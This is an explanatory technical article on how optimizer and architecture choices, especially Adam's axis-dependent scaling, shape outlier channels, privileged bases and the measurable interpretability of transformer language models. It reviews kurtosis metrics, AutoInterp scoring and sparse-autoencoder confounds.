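# Choosing optimizers and architectures to make AI models more interpretable

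## What makes a model's internals readable, and how that is measured

Interpretability researchers try to work out what the internal parts of a trained neural network represent and do. Today they mostly study large language models, which take in text and predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). Training starts from random weights. An algorithm called the optimizer then adjusts them step by step to lower the loss, a measure of how badly the network predicts its training text. The loss directly measures only the predictions, so two networks can reach the same loss while arranging what they have learned quite differently, and one of them may be much easier to read.

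*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) lists four ingredients of training: architecture, data, task and learning rule. Researchers can inspect all four, as well as every weight and activation (the numbers a network computes on the way to its output). On the paper's account, networks are hard to understand because the four ingredients interact in complex ways. Most interpretability work takes the finished network as given and looks for better tools for reading it. A smaller line of work changes the ingredients, chiefly the optimizer and the architecture, in the hope of getting a network that is easier to read.

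Judging that work requires separate evidence that a design changes a network's geometry and that it improves legibility. Geometry is how the activations spread over the available dimensions, while legibility is how easily and accurately a person or tool can say what the network's parts represent and do. A few lines of code can measure geometry, but those measurements alone don't show that the network has become more legible.

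### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector of *d* numbers (768 in a small model, many thousands in a large one) and updates that vector at each layer. The vector being updated is called the residual stream. This view of the architecture goes back to Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021).

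Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, or MLP, which works on each token separately. Both read the stream, compute something, and add the result back. For the MLP, with *x* standing for the stream:

$$h = \phi(W_{\text{up}}\,\text{norm}(x)), \qquad x \leftarrow x + W_{\text{down}}\,h$$

Here $W_{\text{up}}$ and $W_{\text{down}}$ are weight matrices, and $\phi$ is a nonlinearity, a function applied to each coordinate separately. ReLU, for instance, replaces negative numbers with zero. The coordinates of *h* are the MLP neurons, and there are commonly 4*d* of them. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix converts the stream into a score for every possible next token.

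The "norm" in the formula is a normalisation layer, which controls the stream's overall size. RMSNorm divides the vector by its root mean square. LayerNorm subtracts the average of the coordinates before doing the same. In their standard forms, both then multiply each coordinate by its own learned scale, and LayerNorm also adds a learned offset. The per-coordinate scale matters because it is one of the few places where the architecture treats individual coordinates of the stream differently.

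### Features, neurons and a two-feature example

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents internally, such as "this text is in French". In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) describe features as directions in activation space, and the activation vector as a sum of these directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present. They say they have no fully satisfactory definition of "feature". Their working definition, which they acknowledge is slightly circular, is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron.

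It would be convenient if each neuron stood for one feature. Whether it does depends partly on something that has nothing to do with how much the network knows. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, make the point with two features and two neurons. Let the features be "French" and "mentions a dog", and compare a code that lies along the neuron axes with the same code after a 45° rotation:

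| Input | Aligned code (neuron 1, neuron 2) | Rotated code (neuron 1, neuron 2) |
|---|---|---|
| French, no dog | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| Dog, not French | (0, 1) | (−0.71, 0.71) |
| French and a dog | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) |

In the aligned code, neuron 1 is clearly a French detector. In the rotated code, neuron 2 goes up for both French and dogs. A neuron that responds to unrelated concepts like this is called polysemantic, while one that responds to a single concept is monosemantic. The rotated code still contains all the information, because multiplying its two numbers by 0.71 and adding them gives 1 for the French inputs and 0 for the other. The rotation keeps the two feature directions at right angles and only makes the individual neurons hard to read.

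Superposition, a different cause of the same symptom, means storing more features than there are dimensions, so that some directions have to overlap. Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained small networks to represent five features in two dimensions. The networks kept only the two most important features when many were active at once, but stored all five, arranged as a pentagon, when each was absent 90% of the time. The overlap causes interference, in which one active feature looks like faint activity in its neighbours.

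How much interference matters depends on the method used to read the features. Shi and colleagues consider two independent on-off features stored in a single number, $h = f_1 - f_2$. A decoder that applies a ReLU to *h* and to −*h* recovers both features except when both are on at once. If each is on 5% of the time, this decoder explains about 95% of each feature's variance, while the best linear decoder explains at most 50%. A linear probe's failure to find a feature is therefore weak evidence that the feature is absent.

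If neurons are polysemantic because the features sit at an angle to the neuron axes, a design that aligns the features with the axes can fix the problem completely. If the cause is that there are more features than neurons, no rotation will help, but a layer with more neurons might, and so might a tool that looks for directions instead of individual neurons.

The standard tool of that kind is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separately trained network that converts a model's activation vector into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all zero, and rebuilds the original vector from the nonzero ones. Each entry in the list has its own direction and serves as a candidate feature. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) used an SAE in *Towards Monosemanticity* to extract many interpretable features from a one-layer transformer. Features or neurons can serve as the pieces of a circuit, a small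 set of internal parts and connections that accounts for a particular behaviour.

### Which coordinates are special

A privileged basis is a set of coordinate axes that the architecture or the training process treats differently from other directions. In theory the residual stream shouldn't have one, because we can apply any rotation *R* to the whole stream without changing the function the network computes. Each matrix *W* that writes to the stream becomes *RW*, and each matrix *W* that reads from it becomes $WR^{\top}$. The rotations cancel when a layer reads, because $R^{\top}R$ is the identity. RMSNorm without per-coordinate scales is compatible with this, since rotating a vector doesn't change its length. *ARO* (2026), a paper proposing a new optimizer, states that for the function to stay exactly the same, every matrix touching the stream must share one rotation, and the normalisation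 must have no per-coordinate scales left in it (neighbouring matrices can absorb them). *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) adds another exception, an unembedding matrix that the designer has frozen, which can't absorb the rotation.

In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) checked the argument on a trained 200-million-parameter model whose normalisation layers use a single shared scale. They rotated its matrices at random and measured the loss again. The changes were tiny compared with the baseline loss of about 3.02, and smaller than the differences between training runs that started from different random weights.

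MLP neurons are different because the nonlinearity acts on each coordinate separately. For example, ReLU turns the vector (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate the vector by 45°, we get (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). The neighbouring matrices can't compensate for this difference. Neurons can therefore be reordered without changing what the network computes, but not freely rotated, so it makes sense to ask what a single MLP neuron means. Elhage, Hume and colleagues stress, though, that such a privileged basis is only a precondition for readable neurons. It encourages features to line up with the axes, but they often don't.

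The residual stream also behaves differently in practice than in theory. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah found that in a typical layer of their 200-million-parameter model, between 20 and 60 of the 1,280 coordinates took values above 6 in size at some point. If features lay in arbitrary directions, large values would be spread thinly over all the coordinates. A coordinate whose values are much larger than the others on most inputs is called an outlier channel, and its existence means something in training broke the symmetry between directions.

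The rotation argument also explains why training choices could matter. Rotating the stream gives a different set of weights with the same loss, so the data doesn't determine which rotation a model ends up with. The random starting point can affect this, as can the optimizer if its arithmetic treats the axes as special. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) compared nine independently trained copies of Pythia-70m, a small open language model, and found that their streams differed by what looked like random rotations. An SAE from one copy failed outright on another, but after a single corrective rotation it explained between 85% and 99% of the variance.

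A large network can also fit its training data equally well with solutions that are not equivalent under a change of coordinates. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) used training data in which two features both predicted the right answer. Networks trained with plain gradient descent relied on the two features in different proportions than networks trained with Muon, an optimizer that evens out the strength of each update across directions. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026) also reports systematic differences between optimizers when the architecture and training budget are the same. Some researchers argue that optimizers should be designed for the kind of solution they find. But a different mix of features does not necessarily make a network easier to interpret.

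### Two design goals that can conflict

Some designers try to strengthen a basis so that single coordinates carry meaning. The classic example is Anthropic's 2022 paper *Softmax Linear Units*, which replaced the MLP's activation function with one meant to push features onto neurons. In randomized, blinded tests, human judges could then describe what a larger share of neurons responded to.

Others want to remove special axes altogether and spread activations evenly, mostly to help with quantization, which stores numbers with few bits to save memory. Suppose one coordinate of a vector is 60 and the rest are around 1. A 4-bit scheme with whole-number levels from −7 to 7 needs steps of about 8.6 to reach 60, so every other coordinate rounds to zero. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, addressed the sources of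 such outliers together. They trained with Muon, gave each normalisation layer a single shared scale, and added a matrix to redistribute large values from the token embeddings.

Making activations easy to quantize conflicts with making them readable when both goals apply to the same coordinates. Spreading activations perfectly evenly, with features in arbitrary directions, is ideal for 4-bit storage but leaves nothing for a person to find in single coordinates. In principle, a model could avoid this conflict by having sharply selective MLP neurons and evenly spread activations in the residual stream, since the two are different spaces. Outlier channels don't necessarily help a reader, because a coordinate can be very large on nearly every input without carrying any information about the text. An SAE learns its own directions, so it has no obvious need for features to align with the axes.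 Removing outlier channels may therefore not affect interpretability, and only direct measurement can show whether it does.

### Measuring geometry

Kurtosis is the usual statistic for detecting special axes. It is the average fourth power of a set of numbers' deviations from their mean, divided by the square of their variance, so a few extreme values raise it sharply. The literature uses at least three versions of it.

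Elhage, Lasenby and Olah compute the kurtosis of the coordinates of each token's vector and average it over many tokens. If there is no privileged basis, each feature points in a random direction, whose coordinates behave like draws from a Gaussian (the bell curve). Sums of Gaussians are also Gaussian, so the expected kurtosis is that of a Gaussian, which is 3. Their trained model's kurtosis was far above 3, but fell to almost exactly 3 when they randomly rotated the same activations. By their argument, a value above 3 implies a privileged basis, but a value of 3 doesn't rule one out, because axis-aligned features whose own values were Gaussian would produce it too.

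Park and colleagues report excess kurtosis, which is kurtosis minus 3, so a Gaussian scores 0. Their finished design scored 0.04, and an ordinary model trained with Adam, the standard optimizer, scored 1,818.56.

He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, first compute each coordinate's root mean square over many inputs, $s_j$, and only then compare coordinates:

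$$\text{Kurt} = \frac{\frac{1}{d}\sum_j s_j^4}{\left(\frac{1}{d}\sum_j s_j^2\right)^2}$$

This across-neuron version ranges from 1, when all coordinates are equally active, to *d*, when one is far larger than the rest.

Three invented streams, each with 768 coordinates, show how much the versions can differ. Ordinary values are Gaussian with a typical size of 1, and each outlier has size 20.

| Stream | Per-token kurtosis | Excess kurtosis | Across-neuron kurtosis |
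|---|---|---|---|
| No outliers | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Outlier always in the same coordinate | about 92 | about 89 | about 91 |
| Outlier in a different random coordinate for each token | about 92 | about 89 | 1 |

Readers therefore can't interpret a score of 1 or 3 without knowing which formula produced it, and numbers from different papers can't be put on one scale. The bottom row matters most for legibility because a layer of selective neurons, each inactive on most tokens and strongly active on a few, looks much like it. High per-token kurtosis can come from either a useless outlier channel or a highly readable set of neurons.

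Kurtosis measurements also differ in smaller ways. *Towards Fully FP8 GEMM LLM Training at Scale* (2025) points out that, unlike the textbook definition, one used in outlier work doesn't subtract the mean. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) found heavy tails in small blocks of activations even when the kurtosis of the whole array looked moderate. None of these versions of kurtosis measures what any coordinate represents.

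### Measuring legibility

The most common automatic measure is the AutoInterp score. One language model writes a description of a neuron or feature based on text that activates it. A second model, the scorer, uses only that description to predict when the neuron or feature will activate on new text. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways to pose the prediction task. In simulation, the scorer predicts an activation for every token, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations. In detection, the scorer classifies whole passages as activating or non-activating. In fuzzing, it judges whether marked tokens fit the description. Purity measures whether the strongest activations belong only to the described concept.

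Their results cast doubt on comparisons of scores across papers. On two language models, choices in the scoring procedure (which texts, which sample of examples, which model writes the descriptions, how it words them) together accounted for more of the variance in all four scores than the type of SAE did. For the simulation score on the smaller model, the random draw of examples alone accounted for 59% of the variance, and the SAE's architecture for less than 7%. The ten best features on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as expected by chance. Averages over many features were more stable, which helps somewhat here because comparisons between optimizers or architectures rest on averages.

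Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found that in a large public collection of fuzzing runs, the non-activating examples had more marked tokens than the activating ones, 3.6 against 1.9 on average. A rule that ignored the description and only counted marks reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969 when given the number of marks in the non-activating examples, while the language models that used the description reached 0.838. Chen does not show that published rankings are wrong, and the descriptions do carry information. On passages cut to remove a clue about where a feature peaks, one scorer's predictions correlated with the truth at 0.331 when given the real description and 0.013 when given another feature's description. An AutoInterp score on its own is therefore weak evidence of how readable a model is. Comparing two models using the same procedure, over several draws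 and with a shuffled-description control, gives much stronger evidence.

Even a perfect AutoInterp score would not show that the network uses a feature, since a description can predict exactly when the feature activates whether or not the network uses it. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on six levels, and AutoInterp falls well below the top one. The levels run from "some decoder can find it in the activations" to an account that predicts what the network will do in cases the account was not fitted to.

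Circuit measures are closer to how researchers use interpretability in practice. Researchers pick a behaviour, find the parts of the model that seem to produce it, and count them to get the circuit's size. To measure faithfulness, they disable everything outside the circuit, often by replacing activations with their averages, and see how much of the behaviour survives. To measure completeness, they disable the circuit and see how little survives, since any remaining behaviour suggests they missed some parts. Size alone is uninformative, because the whole network is a perfectly faithful and complete circuit for everything it does. The circuit sizes of two designs are comparable only at the same faithfulness, on the same tasks, and with the same way of disabling parts. The choice of unit also matters, because ten SAE features may each stand for a mixture of hundreds of neurons. Even the parts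 of a small circuit may be hard to interpret. Ordinary MLP neurons already support small circuits, so a new design has to improve on that baseline.

The remaining family of measures is SAE quality. Researchers measure how much of the activations' variance an SAE reconstructs with a given number of active features, and how much the model's loss rises when the reconstruction replaces the original activations. A model whose activations break up neatly should do well on both. But the scores depend on the SAE as well as the model, and an SAE tuned for one model may suit another badly. Outlier channels distort the scores further. In the invented stream with a fixed outlier, one coordinate holds about a third of the total squared size. If its sign varies, an SAE can explain about a third of the variance by reconstructing that coordinate alone, so an optimizer that removes outliers will change the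 score even if every other feature stays the same. Shi and colleagues also cite a finding that SAEs whose directions barely move from their random starting points score close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

### Stating the price

When a more readable model predicts worse, whether it is worth using depends on how much worse, which can be measured in three ways. Loss at equal compute is the difference in loss when both designs are trained with the same amount of compute. Compute at equal loss is how much more training compute the readable design needs to match the other's loss. Parameters at equal loss is how many more parameters it needs to match that loss.

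The same design can seem slightly worse or much worse depending on whether the gap is reported in loss or in compute. Suppose loss falls in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.05, which is plausible for language models. A design with 1% higher loss then needs about 22% more compute to catch up, and one with 3% higher loss needs about 80% more.

Compute at equal loss is also easy to mismeasure. *ARO* warns against calculating a speedup from when a new optimizer reaches the loss that the old one had at the end of its run. Training normally finishes with a phase of shrinking steps, which lowers the loss quickly, and this method overstates the speedup because the new optimizer enters that phase sooner. Comparing runs of the same length with the same schedule avoids the problem. It also helps to specify what the compute budget counts. Park and colleagues measured Shampoo, an optimizer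 that tracks correlations between gradients, at about 75% of Adam's training speed, so a comparison per training step would leave out a quarter of its training time. The 2% overhead of their own design is extra time for the same amount of text. It can be treated as overhead at equal loss only because the model predicted about as well as the Adam baseline in their smaller test runs (a perplexity, the exponential of the loss, of 11.2 against 11.4).

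The number of parameters needed to reach a given loss matters most to whoever runs the finished model, since parameters take up memory for as long as the model is in service. This count needs careful interpretation when most weights are zero or most parts of the model are inactive on a given token, because such a model can be far larger on disk than its ordinary counterpart yet do less arithmetic per token.

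## Adam and other diagonal optimizers: why some coordinates become special

The architecture treats the coordinates of the residual stream almost identically, yet ordinary language models put very large values in the same few of them. The main suspected cause is Adam, an optimizer that scales each parameter's step separately. *Adam symmetry theorem* (2025) lists the optimizers used to train the 28 highest-scoring language models on a public index. All the disclosed optimizers were variants of Adam or Muon. Even the Muon runs trained the bias terms (constants that a layer adds to its output) with AdamW, a version of Adam that also shrinks the weights slightly at each step.

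### Why Adam's steps depend on the axes

The gradient $g_t$ lists, for each parameter, how fast the loss rises as that parameter increases. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the simplest optimizer, takes a small step against the gradient of a random batch of data. SGD with momentum does the same with a running average of recent gradients. Adam keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of its gradient and one of its squared gradient:

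$$m_t=\beta_1 m_{t-1}+(1-\beta_1)\,g_t, \qquad v_t=\beta_2 v_{t-1}+(1-\beta_2)\,g_t^2$$

$$\theta_t=\theta_{t-1}-\eta\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon}$$

The squaring, the square root and the division all act on one coordinate at a time. The hats mark a correction for starting both averages at zero ($\hat m_t = m_t/(1-\beta_1^t)$, and likewise for $v_t$). The learning rate $\eta$ sets the overall step size, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Because of the division, a parameter with consistently small gradients moves about as far as one with consistently large gradients.

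On Adam's first step, $\hat m$ equals the gradient and $\sqrt{\hat v}$ equals its absolute value, so every parameter moves by the same amount and only the sign of its gradient matters. If the gradient is (3, 1), SGD's step is (3, 1) and Adam's is (1, 1), ignoring the learning rate and the overall minus sign. With the axes rotated by 45°, the same gradient becomes (1.41, 2.83). Adam's step is again (1, 1), which is (1.41, 0) in the original axes. Adam no longer changes the second parameter, although only the coordinates have changed. SGD's step is still (3, 1) when rotated back.

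SGD is rotationally equivariant, meaning that rotating the parameters merely rotates its whole trajectory. Zhang, Maes and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, write the condition for an optimizer $\mathcal{A}$, a loss $f$ and any rotation $R$ as

$$R\,w_{t+1}=\mathcal{A}\big(\{R\,w_i\}_{i\le t},\,f^{(R)},\,t\big), \qquad f^{(R)}(w)=f(R^{\top}w)$$

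where $w_i$ are the parameters at step *i*. They prove that SGD with momentum satisfies it. Adam doesn't, because squaring the coordinates of a vector and then rotating gives a different result from rotating first and squaring afterwards. The only rotations that leave Adam's behaviour unchanged are those that reorder the axes or flip their signs.

Adam works better in the standard parameter axes than in random ones, but the standard axes aren't the best available. When Zhang and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 with Adam working in a randomly rotated version of the whole parameter space, training slowed by 16%. For an image transformer, the slowdown was 96%. But rotating only among the weights that feed the same neuron did no harm, and rotations computed from the gradients made training faster.

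### Tracing the outliers to Adam

Tim Dettmers, a quantization researcher, reported that some residual-stream coordinates in large transformers reach values up to 20 times larger than any other. This prompted Elhage and colleagues to ask, in their 2023 study of a 200-million-parameter model, why the large values lined up with single coordinates. They considered LayerNorm, limited numerical precision, and Adam as possible causes.

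Replacing LayerNorm with a single-scale version that treats all directions alike did not hurt performance, and the model's activations were, if anything, slightly more heavy-tailed.

The precision argument was that computers lose digits when they add numbers of very different sizes, so a network might do better by keeping large features in separate coordinates. Elhage and colleagues had already rotated a finished model without harm, but precision could still matter during training, so they trained two more models with fixed random rotations wherever a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. The "shared rotation" model used the same rotation everywhere, so all its layers computed in one set of axes while the stream stored the results in another. The "independent rotations" model used a different rotation for every read and write. Both models reached essentially the same loss as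 the baseline, which would be surprising if aligned axes were important for precision.

Both models also had a kurtosis of almost exactly 3 in the stream, the value for a Gaussian. But when the researchers measured activations in the axes the layers compute in, where the weights are stored and Adam does its scaling, the shared-rotation model had heavy tails about as strong as the baseline's. The independent-rotations model had only small tails there, mostly in early layers. Each layer seems to have a weak tendency to favour its own axes, and large outliers seem to develop when all the layers share the same ones.

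Elhage and colleagues provisionally blamed Adam, the strongest remaining axis-dependent operation, but they hadn't trained a model without it. A small 2024 experiment compared Adam with SGD with momentum by training a 12-million-parameter transformer on simple synthetic children's stories. Excess kurtosis rose above 100 under Adam but stayed at about 0 throughout training under SGD. SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss, which is practical only for a very small model.

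In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison on a 130-million-parameter GPT-2 and added RMSProp, which is roughly Adam without the running average $m_t$. The table gives ordinary per-token kurtosis, averaged over layers. All five models use a single-scale normalisation and a modified attention function, and the SGD runs are eight times as long as the others.

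| Optimizer | Kurtosis | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 140.0 | 432.0 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp | 70.5 | 302.2 | 27.4 |
| SGD with momentum | 5.0 | 17.8 | 25.3 |
| SGD without momentum | 3.2 | 13.1 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | 3.0 | 43.5 | 26.8 |

RMSProp, which keeps Adam's squared-gradient average, still produces outliers, while SGD with momentum, which keeps the gradient average, produces hardly any. This suggests that coordinate-by-coordinate scaling is the main source of the outliers, although momentum seems to make the effect larger.

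Kaul and colleagues designed OrthoAdam, in the last row, to keep Adam's speed without its outliers. Before training, it draws a random orthogonal matrix *Q* for each parameter array. At every step it multiplies the gradient by *Q*, computes an ordinary Adam step from the result, and multiplies that step by $Q^{\top}$ before applying it. OrthoAdam still has preferred axes, so it isn't rotationally equivariant, but the axes are random and differ from one weight matrix to the next, much as in the independent-rotations model. The layers therefore share no axes along which an outlier could build up. In a GPT-2 with 1.4 billion parameters, OrthoAdam and the two architectural changes together lowered the kurtosis from 351.9 to 3.0 for all tokens after the first. Perplexity was 13.3, compared with 13.4 for the standard model.

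### Causes besides the optimizer

The two architectural changes turn out to matter a great deal. One concerns attention. An attention head spreads its weight over the current and earlier tokens, and the usual softmax function forces the weights to sum to 1. A head that finds nothing relevant must still put its weight somewhere, and it often ends up on the first token, which is also where the most extreme activations occur. Kaul and colleagues added 1 to the softmax denominator, which lets a head attend to almost nothing. In the 130-million-parameter GPT-2, this change and OrthoAdam fixed largely separate problems:

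| Training | Kurtosis, first token | Kurtosis, later tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Adam, usual softmax | 514.9 | 141.5 |
| Adam, modified softmax | 175.4 | 144.2 |
| OrthoAdam, usual softmax | 446.4 | 20.2 |
| OrthoAdam, modified softmax | 10.1 | 7.3 |

The other change is to the normalisation layers. When Kaul and colleagues kept OrthoAdam and the modified softmax but restored RMSNorm's separate scale for each coordinate, kurtosis rose from 3.0 to 380.9. With LayerNorm it was 188.4. *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models* (2025) found that outlier channels first appeared after the first normalisation layer in every model it examined, and that altering the learned scales for the affected channels reduced the number of outlier channels. Per-coordinate scales can't be the whole explanation, since outliers also appear in Adam-trained models without them. But changing the optimizer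 while leaving the scales in place may do very little to reduce outliers.

*The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers* (Ji, Sabanayagam et al., 2026) attributes special coordinates to residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output. Without them, each new coordinate is a weighted sum of many old ones. Sums of many independent numbers tend towards a Gaussian, so if the inputs have excess kurtosis $\gamma$ and there are *d* coordinates, the outputs have excess kurtosis of order $\gamma/d$. A residual connection adds the old coordinate to this sum, which keeps the excess kurtosis of order $\gamma + 1/d$. The derivation assumes that coordinates are independent, which isn't true of a trained network.

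Results from their 24-layer models roughly fit this argument. Excess kurtosis kept growing in a standard transformer trained with AdamW. It grew less, but was still high, with KL-Shampoo, a second-order optimizer. It stayed near zero only when they removed the residual connections, started from orthogonal weight matrices and used KL-Shampoo. That model averaged 0.435 on eight common-sense benchmarks and completed 1.70 training steps per second, compared with 0.449 and 4.77 for the standard one.

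Residual connections more likely help outliers accumulate than make them inevitable. The OrthoAdam models have residual connections and still reach a kurtosis of about 3. But these connections keep the axes the same from the first layer to the last, so a slight preference for coordinate 17 in each layer, for example, can add up. That would fit the rotation experiments, where the large outliers disappeared once the layers stopped sharing axes.

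### Do outlier channels mean anything?

Kaul and colleagues suspect that outlier channels are artefacts of the optimizer and represent nothing meaningful in the text, because the same channels are large whatever the input. But a nearly constant value can still be useful. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) studied outlier dimensions in the last layer of many language models and found that they make the models more likely to predict frequent words. When a frequent word doesn't suit the context, weights on the remaining dimensions cancel this effect. *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025) also treats outliers as functional. It finds them in a few fixed channels, mostly on tokens that carry little meaning, such as the first token and punctuation.

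These findings are compatible with Adam being the cause. A model may need a direction that favours frequent words, but that direction doesn't have to coincide with a single coordinate. The data could explain why the model needs the direction, and Adam could explain why it aligns with a coordinate. *S2D* (2026), a paper on quantization, makes a slightly different distinction, arguing that the dominant directions in the weights carry meaning but their extreme magnitudes are mostly a by-product of optimization. The OrthoAdam results show that a model can predict equally well without outlier channels, but the model may still do whatever those channels did along some other direction.

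The write-up of the 12-million-parameter experiment mentions early evidence that the features found by sparse autoencoders (SAEs) line up with outlier channels, but gives no figures. Such an alignment would not by itself show that these channels are informative, because an SAE lowers its reconstruction error by capturing any very large activation, informative or not.

In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that a few extreme activations in some models put up to 99.9% of the variance along a single direction. Different training runs of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) rebuild that direction from different sets of features, and those features dominate the importance rankings. On average, 47 of the 50 most important features in one run had no match in another, compared with about 27 of 50 features picked at random. One SAE explained 99.96% of the total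 variance while missing 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction. Delisle and Tan remove that direction before training the SAE and add it back to the reconstruction afterwards. In the affected models, this raised the share of top-50 features that two runs had in common from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%.

This remedy works on a finished model without retraining. It's unclear whether a different optimizer would solve the same problem, because rotating the dominant direction away from the coordinate axes doesn't change how much variance lies along it. In the 1.4-billion-parameter GPT-2, the largest activation on tokens after the first fell from about 7,051 to 132 with OrthoAdam and the architectural changes. Rotation alone could account for most of that drop, since spreading a single value of 7,051 evenly over 2,000 coordinates, a plausible width for such a model, would leave about 158 in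 each. We therefore can't tell from the kurtosis or the largest activation whether the variance along the dominant direction has shrunk or the direction has only rotated.

### Adam also changes which solution a network finds

Outliers are only one effect of Adam's dependence on axes. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, studies models in which the predictions depend on two matrices *U* and *V* only through their product $UV^{\top}$. If *Q* is any orthogonal matrix, then

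$$(UQ)(VQ)^{\top}=UQQ^{\top}V^{\top}=UV^{\top}$$

so rotating both matrices together leaves the loss unchanged. Singh calls this freedom the gauge symmetry. Attention heads have it too, because the score a head gives to a pair of tokens depends on its query and key matrices only through $W_Q^{\top}W_K$.

An optimizer respects the symmetry if starting from rotated matrices merely rotates everything it does afterwards. For a rule $\Phi$ that computes its update from the current gradient *G* alone, Singh adapts an earlier theorem to give an exact criterion:

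$$\Phi(GQ)=\Phi(G)\,Q \ \text{ for all } Q \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \Phi(G)=H(GG^{\top})\,G$$

Here *H* can be any matrix-valued function. One direction is easy to check. Since $(GQ)(GQ)^{\top}=GG^{\top}$, rotating the gradient by *Q* leaves the value of *H* unchanged and multiplies the update by *Q*.

A simpler test works for optimizers that take the steepest step allowed by some norm, which is a measure of the step's size. Such an optimizer respects the symmetry if rotating a matrix from the right never changes its norm. The norm for gradient descent is the square root of the sum of squared entries, and the norm for Muon is the largest singular value. Rotation changes neither. The norm for idealised Adam is the largest entry, which rotation can change. For example, the largest entry of the step (1, 1) is 1, but after a 45° rotation it is 1.41.

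Singh then ran nine optimizers on a problem whose answer was known: recovering a 40 × 40 matrix of rank 3 from 462 random measurements. That is twice the 231 numbers needed to specify such a matrix, but far fewer than its 1,600 entries, so infinitely many other matrices fit the measurements perfectly. The table shows how far each optimizer's answer was from the true matrix, relative to that matrix's size, at the best learning rate tested. Effective rank measures how many directions the answer spreads over.

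| Optimizer | Respects the symmetry | Recovery error | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | Yes | 0.000 | 2.95 |
| Gradient descent | Yes | 0.131 | 4.51 |
| Scalar-Adam (one squared-gradient average for all parameters) | Yes | 0.201 | 5.43 |
| Shampoo | Yes | 0.286 | 6.95 |
| Lion | No | 0.425 | 10.58 |
| Signum (the sign of the momentum) | No | 0.445 | 7.83 |
| RMSProp | No | 0.527 | 12.80 |
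| Adafactor | No | 0.543 | 10.72 |
| Adam | No | 0.573 | 14.37 |

All nine fit the measurements almost perfectly, and the two groups don't overlap. But the symmetry doesn't determine which answer an optimizer finds. Signum breaks the symmetry, yet it recovered larger matrices almost exactly when given twice as many steps. With a fixed damping term, Shampoo did worse than Adam at four of five larger sizes. Muon's error was about 0.91 at the learning rate that fitted the measurements fastest.

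To separate the possible causes, Singh modified Adam so that each row of a matrix shared one squared-gradient average. This restores the symmetry while giving different rows different step sizes. The error fell from 0.570 to 0.461, about 30% of the way to scalar-Adam's 0.201. The rest of the gap comes from the unequal scaling itself. Gradient descent strengthens each direction in proportion to its current size, so it fits the strongest directions first and tends towards low-rank solutions. Adam's division gives weak directions larger steps, which undermines that ordering. The division also makes Adam faster than scalar-Adam, which needed about eight times as many steps.

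The same thing happens inside transformers. Singh trained pairs of small transformers on addition modulo 47, with the same data in the same order. The two models in each pair computed exactly the same function at the start, but one had randomly rotated query and key matrices in each head. Control pairs differed only by a perturbation of about one part in ten million. After a single step of Adam, the rotated pairs' outputs differed by about 10,000 times as much as the control pairs' outputs. By the end of training, their $W_Q^{\top}W_K$ products were 56% apart. Rotated pairs stayed together under SGD and scalar-Adam. Under Muon, they diverged only as much as the control pairs did, which suggests that rounding error caused the divergence.

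Adam's twins had almost the same accuracy, although none of the models had learned addition well (about 40% on unseen sums). In a larger experiment on text, two Adam twins finished with validation losses of 1.579 and 1.585. Averaging the weights of such twins raised the loss by 0.052, even after Singh rotated one to match the other as closely as possible, whereas averaging twins from the equivariant optimizers didn't raise it. So a description of one twin's attention heads may not apply to the other, even though both began as the same function and predict about equally well. Singh didn't test whether either twin was easier to interpret.

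### Does Adam learn richer features than SGD?

If Adam strengthens weak directions, it might also learn properties of the data that SGD neglects. *The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested this on two-layer ReLU networks. In its main example, one class of points forms a cluster on the left, and the other forms two clusters, at the upper right and lower right. The best boundary between the classes is bent. With gradient descent, all the neurons lined up with the horizontal axis, which gave a straight boundary that used only one of the two coordinates. With Adam, the neurons settled into three directions and formed a bent boundary close to the best one. The paper also proves corresponding results for gradient descent and for a simplified Adam that uses only the signs of the gradients.

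They also trained networks to tell handwritten zeros from ones and twos, with a coloured patch in the corner of each image that indicated the correct answer. When they swapped the patch colours at test time, the Adam-trained network was right 86% of the time, compared with 66.6% for the SGD-trained one. In a synthetic task with one simple, unreliable cue and one complex, reliable one, they retrained only the last layer to predict the complex cue. The correlation between the predictions and the cue's true values was 0.87 for the Adam-trained network and 0.51 for the SGD-trained one.

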